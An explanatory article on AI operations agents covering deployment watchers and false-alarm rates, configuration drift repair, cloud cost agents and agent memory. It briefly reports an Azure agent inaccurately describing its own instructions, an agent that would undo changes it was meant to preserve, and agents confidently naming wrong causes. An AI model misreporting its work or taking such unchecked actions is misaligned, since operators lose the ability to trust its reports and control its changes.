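At launch, operators could choose a watcher's sensitivity, according to Grafana Labs' *Automate all the things* (2026). In the current manual, calibration sets the thresholds, and operators who get too many findings can describe the problem and have the watcher recalibrate. They can also choose whether it notifies them of warnings or only of critical issues. Limiting notifications to critical issues reduces interruptions without changing what the watcher detects, whereas lowering its sensitivity would make it miss more.

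A watcher can also run after a pull request merges, either immediately or after a delay of five minutes to an hour. The delay starts at the merge, not the deployment, so if the library's scripts take 20 minutes to build and release a new version, a watcher set to run after five minutes will examine the old version and may well report no problems.

### How many alarms are right

Whatever the method, most deployments are sound, and even a fairly accurate check will then produce many false alarms. Take a company with 200 deployments a day, and suppose, purely for illustration, that 2% are faulty and that the agent flags 90% of the faulty ones and 5% of the sound ones:

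true alarms = 200 × 0.02 × 0.90 = 3.6 a day

false alarms = 200 × 0.98 × 0.05 = 9.8 a day

share of alarms that are right = 3.6 ÷ (3.6 + 9.8) ≈ 27%

An agent that rolled back every flagged release would undo nearly three sound ones for each faulty one. It would also give a clean report to a faulty release about every two and a half days. The share of correct alarms depends heavily on the fault rate, even if the agent's own accuracy stays the same:

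| Share of deployments that are faulty | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.36 | 9.98 | 3.5% |
| 1% | 1.8 | 9.9 | 15% |
| 2% | 3.6 | 9.8 | 27% |
| 5% | 9 | 9.5 | 49% |
| 10% | 18 | 9 | 67% |

When a team improves its testing, fewer faulty releases reach the agent, so a smaller share of its alarms are correct even though the agent is no worse. Better detection hardly helps. At a fault rate of 2%, an agent that flags 5% of sound releases would be right in only 29% of its alarms even if it caught every faulty release. If it flagged only 1% of sound releases, it would be right in 65% of its alarms without any improvement in detection.

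The five-minute and fifteen-minute checks share a baseline, and if it is wrong at five minutes, it will usually still be wrong at fifteen. Requiring both checks to fail would therefore prevent fewer false alarms than if their errors were independent, in which case false alarms would fall from 9.8 a day to about 0.5.

Nobody appears to have published an independent measurement of how many faulty deployments these agents catch, or how many sound ones they flag. The vendors' own figures mostly don't measure this either. AWS, for example, reports that Western Governors University resolved one disruption in 28 minutes instead of an estimated two hours, but that case involved investigating a fault people already knew about.

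The closest evidence comes from companies studying how to predict risk in their own code before release. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) examined changes at Amazon's Prime Video, where about 5% of changes led to incidents. Given six labelled examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 78% of the 149 risky changes in a set of 2,980, but only 16% of its warnings were right. Those figures imply that it flagged roughly 740 changes, including about 22% of the sound ones, a false-alarm rate far higher than the 5% assumed above.

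XGBoost, a conventional method that combines many small decision trees, caught about as many risky changes, and 93% of its warnings were right. It had the advantage of training on Prime Video's own incidents. On public data from Apache's open-source projects, 69% of its warnings were right. Sonnet 4.5 is now more than a year old, and newer models may be better at judging changes directly. A language model was also useful for supplying data to XGBoost. Many of the code measurements it used came from Sonnet 3.7, an even older model.

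At Meta, about two in every 1,000 changes would cause an outage. Liu and colleagues say that holding back the riskiest 10% of changes catches over 40% of outages, which means holding back 100 changes to stop about one outage. A warning that is nearly always wrong can still be worthwhile if it takes a minute to check. To make checking faster, the researchers highlighted the parts of each change that had most influenced the model's attention. Two highlighted blocks, averaging about a quarter of the changed lines, covered the lines responsible for the outage 54% of the time.

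### What a fifteen-minute check misses

Some faults develop too slowly for the first checks to catch. If a new version leaks memory and memory use rises from 50% by one percentage point an hour, it will reach 90% after 40 hours, but at the second check it will have risen by only a quarter of a point, well within ordinary variation. A watcher could report a slow change such as Grafana Labs' example of response times that rise over two days while error rates stay flat. But automatic recalibration, which is on by default and usually weekly, updates the watcher's baseline, so a slow enough decline might become part of it.

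Other faults appear only when many people use the system at once. A query that takes half a second is tolerable on a Tuesday evening but can bring the database down on the first of the month, when the library emails every member a reminder. Another check at the next busy period would catch this, but if a run costs $2, one more check for each of 200 daily deployments adds $400 a day.

The agent also can't detect harm to a service that nobody monitors. Suppose a nightly script uses the same table to print letters about overdue books, and the slow query makes it time out. If the script sends no telemetry and its code sits in a repository that the agent can't read, the agent will report no problems with the deployment even though the letters have stopped.

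Finally, the agent may blame a release for a problem that something else caused. At 200 deployments spread evenly over the day, one goes out about every seven minutes, so two others will typically start during any fifteen-minute check. A backup or a burst of visits from a search engine can also begin just after a release. Reading the diff makes this mistake easier to make, because an agent that knows a query changed already has an explanation when the database slows down. A canary comparison helps if the disturbance affects both versions equally. Otherwise, the engineers can roll back and see whether the slowdown ends, but if a backup caused it and finishes at the same time, the rollback will appear to have fixed it.

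## How an agent handles configuration drift and cloud costs

The library server that an engineer doubled by hand is a case of configuration drift and also adds to the monthly bill. An agent investigating either problem can quickly learn that the server is twice its declared size, when it changed and whose login changed it. It probably won't find any record that the engineer expected a rush of renewals before the school holidays, or that the rush is now over. Ordinary software can detect drift and unusual spending, but the agent has to find the reason for them, which people often don't write down.

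### Comparing declared and actual settings

Terraform, the most widely used tool for infrastructure as code, works with three versions of every setting. The repository's files declare one value, a state file records the value from when Terraform last checked, and the cloud provider holds the actual value, which Terraform has to request separately for each resource. Running `terraform plan` compares these versions and lists the changes that would make the actual settings match the files, and `terraform apply` makes those changes. Terraform treats the files as correct, so the plan would propose halving the size of the library's server.

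A plan also misses anything Terraform doesn't manage. If an engineer creates a new server in the control panel, it won't appear in the configuration files or the state file. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025) solve this in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* by reading the provider's audit log, which records every change to the infrastructure, whichever tool made it.

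The standard preview in CloudFormation, AWS's own tool, compares the new template (the file that declares the intended settings) with the last one deployed and ignores the actual settings. In November 2025, AWS added a preview that compares all three (AWS, 2025). According to AWS's *Using drift-aware change sets*, the new preview still relies on the last deployed value for passwords and other secrets, and for more than two dozen resource types. It also ignores settings that the operator has handed over to AWS, such as the number of servers in a group that grows and shrinks with traffic. These settings often differ from the template, and an agent that reported every difference would make the few important ones hard to find.

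### A memory limit raised during an outage

AWS's *Safely Handle Configuration Drift with CloudFormation Drift-Aware Change Sets* describes a typical case. A team deploys a small program with a memory limit of 128 MB. During an outage, an engineer raises the limit to 512 MB in the control panel. Later, a colleague who doesn't know this changes the limit in the template to 256 MB. The standard preview shows an increase from 128 MB to 256 MB, but the deployment would cut the limit from 512 MB to 256 MB, which might bring the outage back. The three-way preview shows this cut.

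An agent that starts when software detects this drift can search the audit log for the call that changed the limit, and find the engineer's login and the time, 2:10 a.m. It can then look for an incident at that hour and check how much memory the program has used since. If the program now regularly needs 400 MB, the higher limit is still necessary. If it has stayed below 100 MB, the higher limit may no longer be needed, or the conditions that caused the outage may not have recurred yet.

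The agent can then restore the declared value, update the declaration or ask someone. Restoring is right when the change was a mistake or meant to be temporary. In another of AWS's examples, a developer opens a port for remote login while debugging and forgets to close it, and the team closes it by restoring the template's settings. Restoring the memory limit, however, could bring the outage back. The outage might not return until the next busy evening, when nobody would connect it with a routine clean-up days earlier.

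If the agent changes the template to 512 MB instead, the next deployment will keep the engineer's fix, and CloudFormation will clear the drift without changing the program. But if the agent handled the open port the same way, it would write a security hole into the approved template, and every copy of the system built from that template would have it too. Later drift checks wouldn't detect the hole, because the template and the system would match.

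Asking has risks even though it changes nothing. While the agent waits for an answer, the port stays open, and the next deployment may overwrite the memory limit anyway. The engineer who knows the answer may be asleep or may have left the company. The agent should therefore send its question to a named person with a deadline, and hold back deployments that would overwrite the setting until it has an answer. Git-Ape, an agent for Azure infrastructure, also lets users ignore a difference and mark it as known, which suits harmless changes that don't need to be discussed again.

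A sensible default depends on which mistake would do less harm. Extra memory usually costs a few dollars, so an agent can keep it and ask. An open port can let an intruder in, so it is better to close it quickly and apologize to anyone who was using it.

In a Microsoft demonstration described in *Event-Driven IaC Operations with Azure SRE Agent* (Suri, 2026), an engineer makes three changes by hand while a web application is slow. She adds tags, weakens the minimum encryption standard and moves the application to a larger service plan, which raises the cost from about $13 to $73 a month. The next morning, a drift check starts the agent, which recommends removing the tags at any convenient time, restoring the encryption standard immediately and keeping the larger plan until someone fixes the slow code.

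Those are good recommendations, but the agent's instructions already included a rule never to revert critical drift that was mitigating an incident, so the demonstration shows it applying that rule to a case built to fit it. The agent also reported that extra computing power couldn't fix the slow code, which casts some doubt on how much the larger plan was helping. Keeping it for a few days was still reasonable at about $2 a day. When the agent later reviewed its own instructions, it reported that they had no guidance on linking drift to incidents, although Suri describes that guidance as part of the original file.

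The agent's work would be easier if the engineer recorded her reason when she made the change, perhaps by tagging the resource with the incident number and a review date. CloudFormation's drift-aware preview doesn't remove tags that were never in the template, so they would survive later deployments, and the agent could read them instead of reconstructing the incident from logs.

### Tests on infrastructure code and drift

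Language models were once much worse at infrastructure code than at ordinary programming. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026) cites a 2024 result in which GPT-4 solved 86.6% of a set of Python tasks but only 19.36% of a set of Terraform tasks. Terraform code must match a provider's current list of settings, which covers more than 1,000 resource types for AWS alone, and often must also satisfy the organization's own policies.

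Code can also look right but do the wrong thing. *SWE-InfraBench* (2026) has models edit existing infrastructure code and then runs tests on the result. Mistral Large produced edits that fitted into the codebase 89% of the time, but only 14% of its solutions were correct. Models do much better when they can see their errors and try again. *IaC-Guard-V* (2026) describes a system that reached deployment success rates of 54.6% to 91.6% within ten attempts, depending on the setup. It also describes an earlier study in which the benefit levelled off after about five attempts. A successful deployment shows that the provider accepted the code, but not that the code does what the operator wanted.

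The most relevant test of drift repair comes from Yang and colleagues, several of whom work at AWS. Their system, NSync, updates configuration files to match changes people made by hand. It first removes read-only calls and repeated attempts from the audit log. A language model then labels each remaining call as creating, deleting, updating, attaching or detaching something, and fixed rules remove steps that had no lasting effect, such as creating a server and then deleting it. Finally, an agent edits the files and checks its work with a read-only report of the remaining differences, because testing a patch on the live system would be dangerous.

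The researchers tested NSync on 372 cases of drift in five public Terraform projects, the largest with 1,930 resources. NSync was right on the first attempt in 80% of cases, compared with 49% for a plain agent with file-editing tools and a command line. Given three attempts, NSync succeeded at least once in 97% of cases and the plain agent in 71%. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so current models would probably do better.

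After reading the long output of `terraform plan`, the plain agent sometimes concluded that applying the old files would fix the drift. Doing so would have undone the changes it was supposed to preserve. Much of NSync's advantage came from a shorter report written for this task. Without that report, NSync's success rate over three attempts on one project fell from 98% to 60%.

NSync assumes that every manual change should stay, so the agent would write the forgotten login port into the files along with the memory limit. The researchers leave the choice between keeping and reverting a change to future work. The 80% therefore measures how well the agent carries out a decision that someone has already made.

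A failed tool can also lead an agent to see drift where there is none. If a log-reading tool returns an empty page, the service may have logged nothing or the tool may be broken. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns et al., 2026) requires an agent to check each property in two different ways before reaching a conclusion, for example by requesting a program's logs through the usual tool and also reading the log file directly. The researchers made some tools return nothing and ran a set of incident tasks with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. A standard agent completed 27.3% of the tasks and RIVA completed 50.0%.

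With working tools, the scores were 28.0% and 43.8%. RIVA oddly did better with broken tools than with working ones, so the exact percentages don't deserve much weight. The tasks also involved general faults in a test system, not real configuration drift. Still, a second check is a small burden compared with mistakenly repairing a healthy server, and operators can require one without adopting the rest of the design.

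### From a jump in spending to a cause and an owner

*FinOps* is the practice of managing cloud spending jointly between finance and engineering teams. AWS released a preview of its FinOps Agent on 9 June 2026 (AWS, 2026). The agent answers questions about costs, writes reports and investigates unusual spending. A separate service monitors the bill and sends an event when spending is abnormal. An operator can have the agent investigate only jumps over a certain amount, such as $1,000. The library's doubled server would probably never reach that threshold, so the operator would have to find it in a routine report.

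AWS's *Introducing AI-Powered Cost Investigations For Cost Anomalies* illustrates an investigation with an invented case in which a company's database spending rises sharply overnight. The software first breaks the increase down by service, account, region and type of use, and traces most of it to databases in one development account. It then checks whether the company used more or paid more for the same use. A higher price might only mean that a discount now applies to a different account, in which case no engineer's action caused the increase.

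In this case, the company's usage rose, so the software searches the audit log for entries from around the time the increase began. It finds that a role named `rds-platform-deploy` enlarged a group of databases for a load test and that nobody shut them down afterwards. Daily spending is now about 12 times the account's usual level. A person forwards the findings to the team that owns the databases, and an engineer replies that they forgot to end the test. The whole process takes about 20 minutes.

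The engineer's reply established that nobody needed the databases any more, which the records couldn't show. The audit log might have looked the same if the team had extended the test on purpose. Many people and scripts also often share a role, so the role may identify a deployment system without showing who asked for the change.

Some causes of a cost increase leave no entry in the audit log. According to AWS's *Investigating anomaly root causes with Amazon Q Developer*, the log doesn't record reads of stored files by default. If a faulty program downloads the same files a million times, the agent may trace the cost to the storage service but not to the program. More visitors can also raise the bill without any change to the configuration. Cost data for individual resources goes back only 14 days, so a team that waits a month gets a less specific answer.

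According to the same page, the software "does not fabricate an explanation" when it can't find a definite cause. In the agent's user guide, AWS (2026) is more cautious and tells users to treat the cause the agent names as a starting point because it may be wrong. That seems the better advice, since someone else's deployment can easily coincide with a rise in spending without causing it.

The agent looks up the owner in a file that the operator uploads, which lists a team and a contact for each account. If the company reorganizes and nobody updates the file, the agent will attribute the spending to the wrong team. The agent can open a ticket in the issue tracker Jira but can't assign it, so the ticket goes to the Jira project's default assignee.

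There is little independent evidence on how good such agents are. *FinOps Agent* (2025), a study of a research prototype unrelated to the AWS product, found that with some models the agent performed about as well as a human practitioner. The study's measures included the quality of the agent's plan and whether it called the right tools. These measures are useful for judging the agent as an analyst, but they don't show what happens to a service after someone acts on its advice.

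### Which cost actions an operator can undo

AWS's FinOps Agent can't carry out its own recommendations. The only external changes it can make are opening Jira tickets, commenting on them and posting Slack messages. TechTarget's *AWS launches FinOps agent, expands Bedrock cost tracking* (2026) also reported at launch that the agent doesn't change infrastructure. The agent's recommendations come from two older AWS services. One of them, Compute Optimizer, can carry out some recommendations itself, under rules the operator sets.

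Some of these recommendations are much easier to reverse than others. A team can correct a wrong report if nobody has acted on it. It can also return a server to its old size, but members may have slow pages until someone notices the problem, and the change may require a restart. It can restore deleted data only if a copy exists.

A long-term purchase commitment is also hard to reverse, because the customer gets a lower price by promising to spend a fixed amount every hour, usually for one or three years. A promise of $1 an hour for a year comes to $8,760. If the library moves to another provider after three months, it still owes about $6,570 for computing it no longer uses. The library knows its largest possible loss when it signs, though, whereas a deleted disk may turn out to be worth hundreds of times what the deletion saved.

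AWS recommends that customers automate cost work in four tiers, with a safeguard for each:

| Tier | AWS's examples | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read-only insights | Cost reports, anomaly investigations | The user can see the reasoning |
| 2. Simple changes | One-click deletion of idle disks, actions when a budget runs out | A person previews and approves each action |
| 3. Rule-based automation | Recurring clean-up under the customer's own rules | Permissions and rules limit what the automation can touch |
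| 4. Autonomy with boundaries | Continuous monitoring, reporting and ticketing | Limits on the blast radius, and rollback |

A product marketing manager at the seller wrote this account, which encourages customers to grant more access as they become comfortable. The tiers rank actions by how little a person is involved, which is a poor guide to how much damage they can do. Deleting a disk is in tier 2, while the examples in tier 4 are mostly reports and tickets. An operator would do better to choose safeguards based on how much damage a mistake would do, and could reasonably let an agent write reports unsupervised for years but never let it delete anything.

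The description of tier 4 also includes more than the product can do yet. In it, the agent deletes an idle disk and restores it from a backup, but the user guide doesn't list deletion among the agent's actions. Jerry Rapisarda, AWS's director of cost management, was more careful in SiliconANGLE's *AWS launches FinOps agent to bring AI cost governance to cloud spend* (2026), saying that agents still have to earn trust before they act fully autonomously.

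### When deleting an idle disk pays

Suppose Compute Optimizer finds a 100 GiB disk that no server is using. At the price of $0.08 per GiB a month in AWS's *Comparing Amazon EBS volume types gp2 and gp3*, deleting it saves $8 a month, or $96 a year. But the disk may hold the only copy of something important, such as ten years of loan records that would cost $50,000 to reconstruct. Deletion breaks even when the expected loss equals the saving:

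break-even probability = $96 ÷ $50,000 = 0.00192, or about 0.19%

The library should keep the disk if the chance that it holds such data is higher than about 0.19%. An engineer who is 99% sure that nobody needs the disk is not sure enough to delete it, because the remaining 1% chance carries an expected loss of $500, five times the yearly saving. Counting three years of savings raises the break-even point to 0.58%, which is still below 1%.

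Keeping a *snapshot*, a stored copy of the disk's contents, reduces this saving. Standard snapshots cost $0.05 per GB a month, according to AWS's *Pricing and billing for archiving Amazon EBS snapshots*, and a first snapshot includes all the data written to the disk. If the disk is full, the snapshot costs $60 a year and the saving falls to $36. An archived snapshot costs $15 a year, which leaves a saving of $81, but restoring it costs another $3.

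In return, an engineer can now restore the data after a mistake instead of losing it. The table assumes this work takes $200 of the engineer's time. It also shows the effect of a 1% chance that the snapshot is gone when somebody needs it.

| Choice | Saving per year | Expected loss if someone needs the data | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete without a snapshot | $96 | $50,000 | 0.19% |
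| Keep a standard snapshot | $36 | $200 | 18% |
| Same, with a 1% chance that it is missing | $36 | $698 | 5.2% |
| Keep an archived snapshot | $81 | $203 | 40% |
| Same, with a 1% chance that it is missing | $81 | $701 | 12% |

With a snapshot, even a slightly unreliable one, it is reasonable to delete most disks that look idle. Keeping the snapshot reduces the savings by $15 to $60 a year, which is a small price for the protection. The 1% chance that the snapshot fails accounts for most of the remaining expected loss, so protecting the snapshot matters more than restoring it faster.

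A snapshot whose disk no longer exists looks like waste, so the next clean-up may well propose deleting it. According to AWS's *Automation events*, Compute Optimizer can't reverse a deletion once its original snapshot is gone. Since February 2026, AWS has tagged these snapshots to link each one to the deletion that produced it (AWS, 2026). An operator can tell any agent or script to leave tagged snapshots alone. Even when a snapshot survives, the restored disk gets a new ID, so a script that looks for the old one will fail.

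Compute Optimizer always takes a snapshot before it deletes a disk, but the snapshot is optional in a separate AWS routine for deleting unused disks. An agent with permission to run both could make a mistaken deletion permanent by using the second without taking a snapshot.

A disk that looks idle may still be needed. AWS recommends deleting disks that no server has used for at least 32 days. If the library attaches a disk only for its annual stocktake, that disk will qualify for deletion for about eleven months of the year. AWS advises customers to try their first rules on development and test systems, where deleting a needed disk does less harm.

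A badly written rule can apply to far more resources than its author intended. According to AWS's *Automation rules*, a rule without criteria applies to every region and account the operator has selected. The effect of missing tags is less obvious and depends on the condition used. With the value "production", `StringNotEquals` skips disks labelled as production and disks with no label, while `StringNotEqualsIfExists` includes the unlabelled ones. For deletion, the library should include only disks that someone has explicitly labelled as test disks, since its engineers know least about unlabelled disks.

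### Savings and spare capacity

An agent with only a savings target will tend to treat spare capacity as waste. Suppose the library runs two servers, each busy 40% of the time. One server could do all the work by being busy 80% of the time, so the agent recommends removing the other to save $70 a month.

The pages would get slower immediately. In the simplest queueing model, the average response time is the time the work takes divided by the share of time the server is free. A page that needs 0.1 seconds of work takes about 0.17 seconds at 40% use and 0.5 seconds at 80%. If monthly reminder emails then raise traffic by a quarter, the single server reaches 100% and requests pile up, whereas the two servers would each have been at 50%.

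The library would also lose its protection against failure. If each server is down 0.5% of the time and their failures are independent, both are down together for about 13 minutes a year, whereas a single server would be down for about 44 hours. Real failures often have a common cause, so both servers would be down together for somewhat longer than 13 minutes, but still far less than 44 hours.

The saving shows up on the next bill, but the harm may not appear until a server fails months later. An agent that runs every week can make the problem worse in small steps, because each time it compares recent use with the current size and trims whatever looks unnecessary. If it looks back only two weeks, most of its runs will miss the monthly peak. It may also treat the memory limit that the engineer raised during the outage as oversized.

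By default, AWS's FinOps Agent lists recommendations with the largest estimated savings first, which can put essential backup resources near the top. A standby database is expensive and does almost nothing until the main one fails, so it looks like a good candidate for deletion.

Microsoft defines optimization as improving cost, performance, resilience and sustainability together. That is a better goal, but an agent still needs to know how much slower a page may become in exchange for $70. Fixed limits are easier to check than a general instruction to balance these aims. For example, the library could let the agent look for savings only under these conditions:

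- Every public service keeps at least two servers.
- Neither server exceeds 50% use at the highest peak of the past 13 months, so that one can carry the whole load if the other fails.
- Standby systems and backups are off limits.
- The agent changes one service at a time and waits through a monthly peak before it changes that service again.

With AWS's agent, the operator can write such rules in an uploaded file, for instance to ignore resizing advice for production accounts, but the model has to read and follow them. If an agent can act on its own recommendations, a separate program should check the limits before each change. Compute Optimizer also lets operators set how far back it looks and which levels of processor and memory use count as safe, and it shows a performance risk next to each estimated saving.

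The operator should also check whether the savings are real. Compute Optimizer's dashboard shows estimates made at the time of each change, and AWS says they don't reflect actual savings. If an engineer has to enlarge a server a week after the automation shrank it, the original estimate can still make the change look like a success. Comparing the bill, response times and number of incidents from before the change with those from a full month after it would be a much better measure.

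## What the agent remembers between runs

When the library's agent found the doubled server, it had to ask the engineer why she had doubled it, because no record explained the change. If the agent writes down her answer, it can read it in a run three months later instead of asking again. A language model retains nothing from one run to the next, so the platform saves such answers as text and puts some of that text into the prompts of later runs. An operator can therefore read and correct the agent's memory like any other document, but the agent can also act on a note that no person has opened.

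### What the notes contain

A record of past causes might list three nights when the slow-renewals alarm went off because the database had run out of connections. A map of the system would show which pages share that database and which repository holds the code for each. A procedure gives the steps for restoring a backup. A *directive* is a standing order from an operator, such as never to restart the renewal service during opening hours.

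AWS calls a stored procedure a skill and a stored fact a memory. According to AWS's *DevOps Agent Memories*, each memory is a single text file, and related files form a *memory store*. AWS introduced memories in June 2026, but the system maps and the notes on using tools are older. AWS's *Learned Skills* describes them as skills, and AWS moved them into memory in August.

| What AWS's agent keeps | Who writes it | When a run reads it | How it changes |
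|---|---|---|---|
| Past causes of each alarm | A learning agent | If the store looks relevant | Daily updates, deletion after two weeks without one |
| Map of the system | The learning agent | If the store looks relevant | Rebuilt when an integration changes, and on a schedule |
| Notes on using tools | The learning agent | If the store looks relevant | Rebuilt every 30 investigations |
| Directives | Operators, through chat | If the store looks relevant | Operators edit or delete them |
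| Agent instructions | Operators | In every session | Operators edit them |

The third column matters most for directives. Despite their name, they sit in a memory store, which the agent opens only if it judges the store relevant. If an operator tells the agent in chat never to restart the renewal service during opening hours, the agent may not read that rule in some runs. Such a rule belongs in the agent instructions, which every session includes. If breaking it would do serious damage, the operator should remove the agent's permission to restart the service.

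### How AWS's agent writes, finds and deletes a note

Suppose the slow-renewals alarm goes off on Monday night and the agent traces the fault to exhausted database connections. A separate learning agent runs once a day, provided the company has had any investigations in the past two weeks, and reads the recent ones. It writes or updates a file for this alarm with the cause and evidence from each investigation. If the fault returns within hours, the file may not yet include Monday's investigation.

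When an alarm recurs, the new run starts with only the names and descriptions of the memory stores, which keeps the prompt short. If a store of past causes looks useful, the agent lists its files and opens the one for that alarm. The agent can therefore miss information in a badly described store. Takayama (2026), in *I tried creating a custom memory store with DevOps Agent*, quotes AWS's warning that the agent skips a store "even when the answer is inside" if it has a label such as "notes" or "misc". AWS recommends describing what the store holds and when to read it.

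Every update creates a new version, and the older ones stay available. An operator can switch off a single note or a whole store without deleting it. The file of past causes disappears after two weeks without an update, or earlier if the store is full and the file is the oldest. In June a store could hold 200 notes.

That expiry rule works well for a fault that comes back every few days, but badly for the library's reminder emails, which overload the database on the first of each month. The agent would learn the cause on 2 June and, if the alarm didn't go off again, lose it in the middle of the month, two weeks before the next emails. The rule also doesn't check accuracy, so a wrong explanation for an alarm that goes off every week gets a new entry each time and may never expire.

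Other products have different rules for deleting notes. According to kagent's *Agent memory*, the manual for an open-source system that runs agents on Kubernetes, notes expire after 15 days unless the operator changes the setting. Lens, a tool for managing Kubernetes, deletes notes older than 30 days if their importance score is below 3 and keeps the rest indefinitely. HKU SPACE's *Designing lifecycle policies for AgentCore memory*, a guide to Amazon's platform for building agents, recommends keeping general facts longer than records of single events, and procedures longest of all. None of these rules depends on whether the system has changed since the note was written.

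AWS added more ways to create and combine notes in the autumn. Since 4 September, the agent has recorded a *reflection* whenever an operator corrects a failed investigation. This is a lesson attached to the investigation's alarm so that later investigations can avoid the same mistake. On 13 November, AWS documented a search that finds notes by meaning and a way to copy pages from a company's Confluence wiki into a store. On 18 November, it documented a process called memory *dreaming* and a *knowledge graph*, which generally means a set of facts stored as links between named things, such as a page and the database it uses.

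Anthropic had announced a feature of the same name in May. Inventive HQ's *Claude agents dreaming explained* describes a scheduled process that reads the existing notes and a batch of transcripts from recent sessions. It then writes a reorganized set of notes, merging duplicates and settling contradictions in favour of the latest information. AWS's version may differ in detail. Consolidating notes is sensible, because a daily learning process soon produces several notes about the same fault. But the latest information can be wrong, especially if it comes from a mistaken diagnosis the night before.

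### Evidence that memory helps

The best test so far supports giving agents memory, with one large reservation about its form. In *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications*, Li, Anderson and colleagues (2026) built an agent that looks after Kubernetes applications and writes its own memory. After it repairs a fault, it writes a *playbook*, which explains how to recognize and fix that fault, with scripts for the routine parts. It also writes a *detector*, a short ordinary program that checks the system for the same condition.

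One detector looks for services whose settings refer to a configuration file that doesn't exist. When it finds one, it gives the agent the matching playbook with the names of the service and the missing file filled in. The stored playbook has placeholders for these names, so it also works for a service that has never had this fault. Before acting, the agent checks that the file is missing. Detectors don't use a language model, so the system costs very little to run when nothing is wrong.

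The researchers injected 200 incidents, many with several faults at once, into four open-source demonstration applications. They ran the same sequence with four agents, each with a different kind of memory and all using Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Memory | Correct diagnosis | Fault repaired | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 78.2% | 62.7% |
| Past investigations, found by similarity of text | 65.3% | 76.6% | 59.4% |
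| Past investigations, which the agent chooses itself | 43.4% | 63.3% | 31.8% |
| Playbooks and detectors | 75.3% | 80.9% | 65.4% |

The gap between the first and last rows is about five incidents in 200, which could easily be chance. But the agent in the third row, which could read summaries and full transcripts of its earlier work, solved half as many incidents as one that remembered nothing. It spent its effort searching records that grew with every incident, and once an old case looked relevant, it kept pursuing that explanation after the evidence had begun to suggest a different one.

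A second experiment measured how much playbooks help when a fault recurs. The agent learned from 50 incidents, and the researchers then froze its memory and gave it 30 new incidents with the same underlying faults in different places. Memory cut the median time to a resolution by 52%, from 584 to 282 seconds, and the median use of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) from 5.4 million to 2.2 million. The agent fully solved 18 of the 30 incidents with memory and 19 without it.

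On 30 incidents with unfamiliar faults, both agents solved 17. The detectors offered an irrelevant playbook in nine of these cases, and the agent looked at it and discarded it every time. The price was 17.7% more tokens at the median. From these figures one can estimate how often faults must recur before memory saves tokens overall. If an unfamiliar fault also takes about 5.4 million tokens without memory, the overhead is 0.96 million, while a familiar fault saves 3.2 million:

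break-even share of familiar faults = 0.96 ÷ (3.2 + 0.96) ≈ 23%

This estimate is rough because it treats medians as averages and leaves out the work of writing the notes. A service whose faults are nearly always new would gain little from this kind of memory.

Li and colleagues also compared ways of finding the right playbook. Detectors took 11 seconds and used no tokens. About half of the playbooks they returned were relevant, and they found 73% of the relevant ones. An agent that browsed the playbooks itself did slightly better on both measures but took eight minutes. Searching by text similarity did worst, with only 8% of its results relevant, because an incident appears as specific symptoms while a playbook describes a general fault.

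Microsoft's engineers had the same problem. In *The Agent that investigates itself*, an account by the Azure SRE Agent team, sanchitmehta (2026) explains that two descriptions of one fault can use almost entirely different words, and that no refinement of the search fixed this. The team replaced the search with linked text files on subjects such as ownership, logs and known failures, which the agent opens one after another. When the team gave the agent its whole working environment as files, engineers judged that 75% of its investigations of new kinds of incident addressed the real cause, up from 45%. Those files included the source code, so memory accounts for only part of the gain. Given Microsoft's trouble with search, AWS's new search by meaning is worth testing on old incidents before anyone relies on it to suggest causes.

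Only the deployment experiment used all 11 applications that the abstract says the results cover. In that experiment, a short description of each application's structure reduced the time and tokens needed to get it running by up to 47.5%. The fault experiments injected faults into four applications, where a recurring fault is easier to recognize than it would be in a company's own systems. They also covered a series of incidents rather than a year of ordinary software changes, so they don't show how well playbooks keep working as software changes.

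### Notes that outlive the system

One of AWS's examples of a directive is "Lambdas are no longer used. The service uses Fargate." Lambda and Fargate are AWS services for running code, and a team that has just moved from Lambda to Fargate would sensibly record the change. If the team moves one component back to Lambda a year later and forgets to update the directive, the agent may never check Lambda's logs when that component fails. It would find nothing wrong in Fargate and could reasonably conclude that the fault lay elsewhere.

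A stale note can look correct because it is clear, an operator wrote it, and it was once true. Copying an old company wiki into memory can bring in hundreds of such pages at once. According to sanchitmehta, the team at Microsoft has not solved staleness and relies on dates and explicit remarks that an entry no longer applies. Someone can add such a remark only if they know about the entry.

Li and colleagues' system links its notes to the code. When a change removes or renames something that a playbook or detector mentions, the system marks that entry for review. In June, the library's team moved the loan queue into the renewal service's memory. The system would catch a deleted service, but it would probably miss this change because the service kept its name and only the consequences of restarting it changed.

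The researchers also decided never to delete a playbook for lack of use because, they argue, an agent would struggle to rediscover a repair needed only once a year. AWS's two-week rule removes old errors sooner but also loses rare knowledge. For causes of faults, keeping the note and checking it before use seems better, since a check, such as whether a file is missing, takes minutes. Directives are harder because an agent can't test whether an operator still wants something.

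### Wrong diagnoses that confirm themselves

*AWS just shipped an AI on-call engineer. We tested it*, from AWS Fundamentals, reports that AWS's agent can confidently name the wrong cause. Without memory, the agent doesn't carry that mistake into the next run. Suppose instead that it has memory, and a nightly backup slows the library's database. The agent blames the latest release, and the learning agent saves that explanation under the alarm. The next night, the agent reads the file and looks for a recent release, which it finds because the library's engineers release often. The file now lists two investigations with the same cause. After five nights, it appears to show a well-established pattern, even though the last four diagnoses all started from the first.

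Memory can raise an agent's average performance while this is happening. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent without notes is right 70% of the time, that a correct note raises this to 90%, and that a wrong one lowers it to 40%. If each diagnosis becomes the note for the next incident with the same alarm:

second incident = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 75%

Over many incidents the rate settles at 80%, which an operator watching the average sees as a gain of ten points. But at any moment one alarm in five has a wrong note, and for those alarms the agent does far worse than it would with no memory.

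The agent that chose among its own past investigations may have suffered from this. It saved a history after every incident but diagnosed only 43% of incidents correctly, so more than half of its saved histories came from a wrong or incomplete diagnosis. Li and colleagues didn't separate this effect from that of the volume of text. According to sanchitmehta, Microsoft's first memory system had a similar weakness, in that a limited agent learned from its own limited sessions. Microsoft's engineers could read about 50 of 10,000 investigations a week, and they picked those with low scores, which would miss a wrong diagnosis that scored well.

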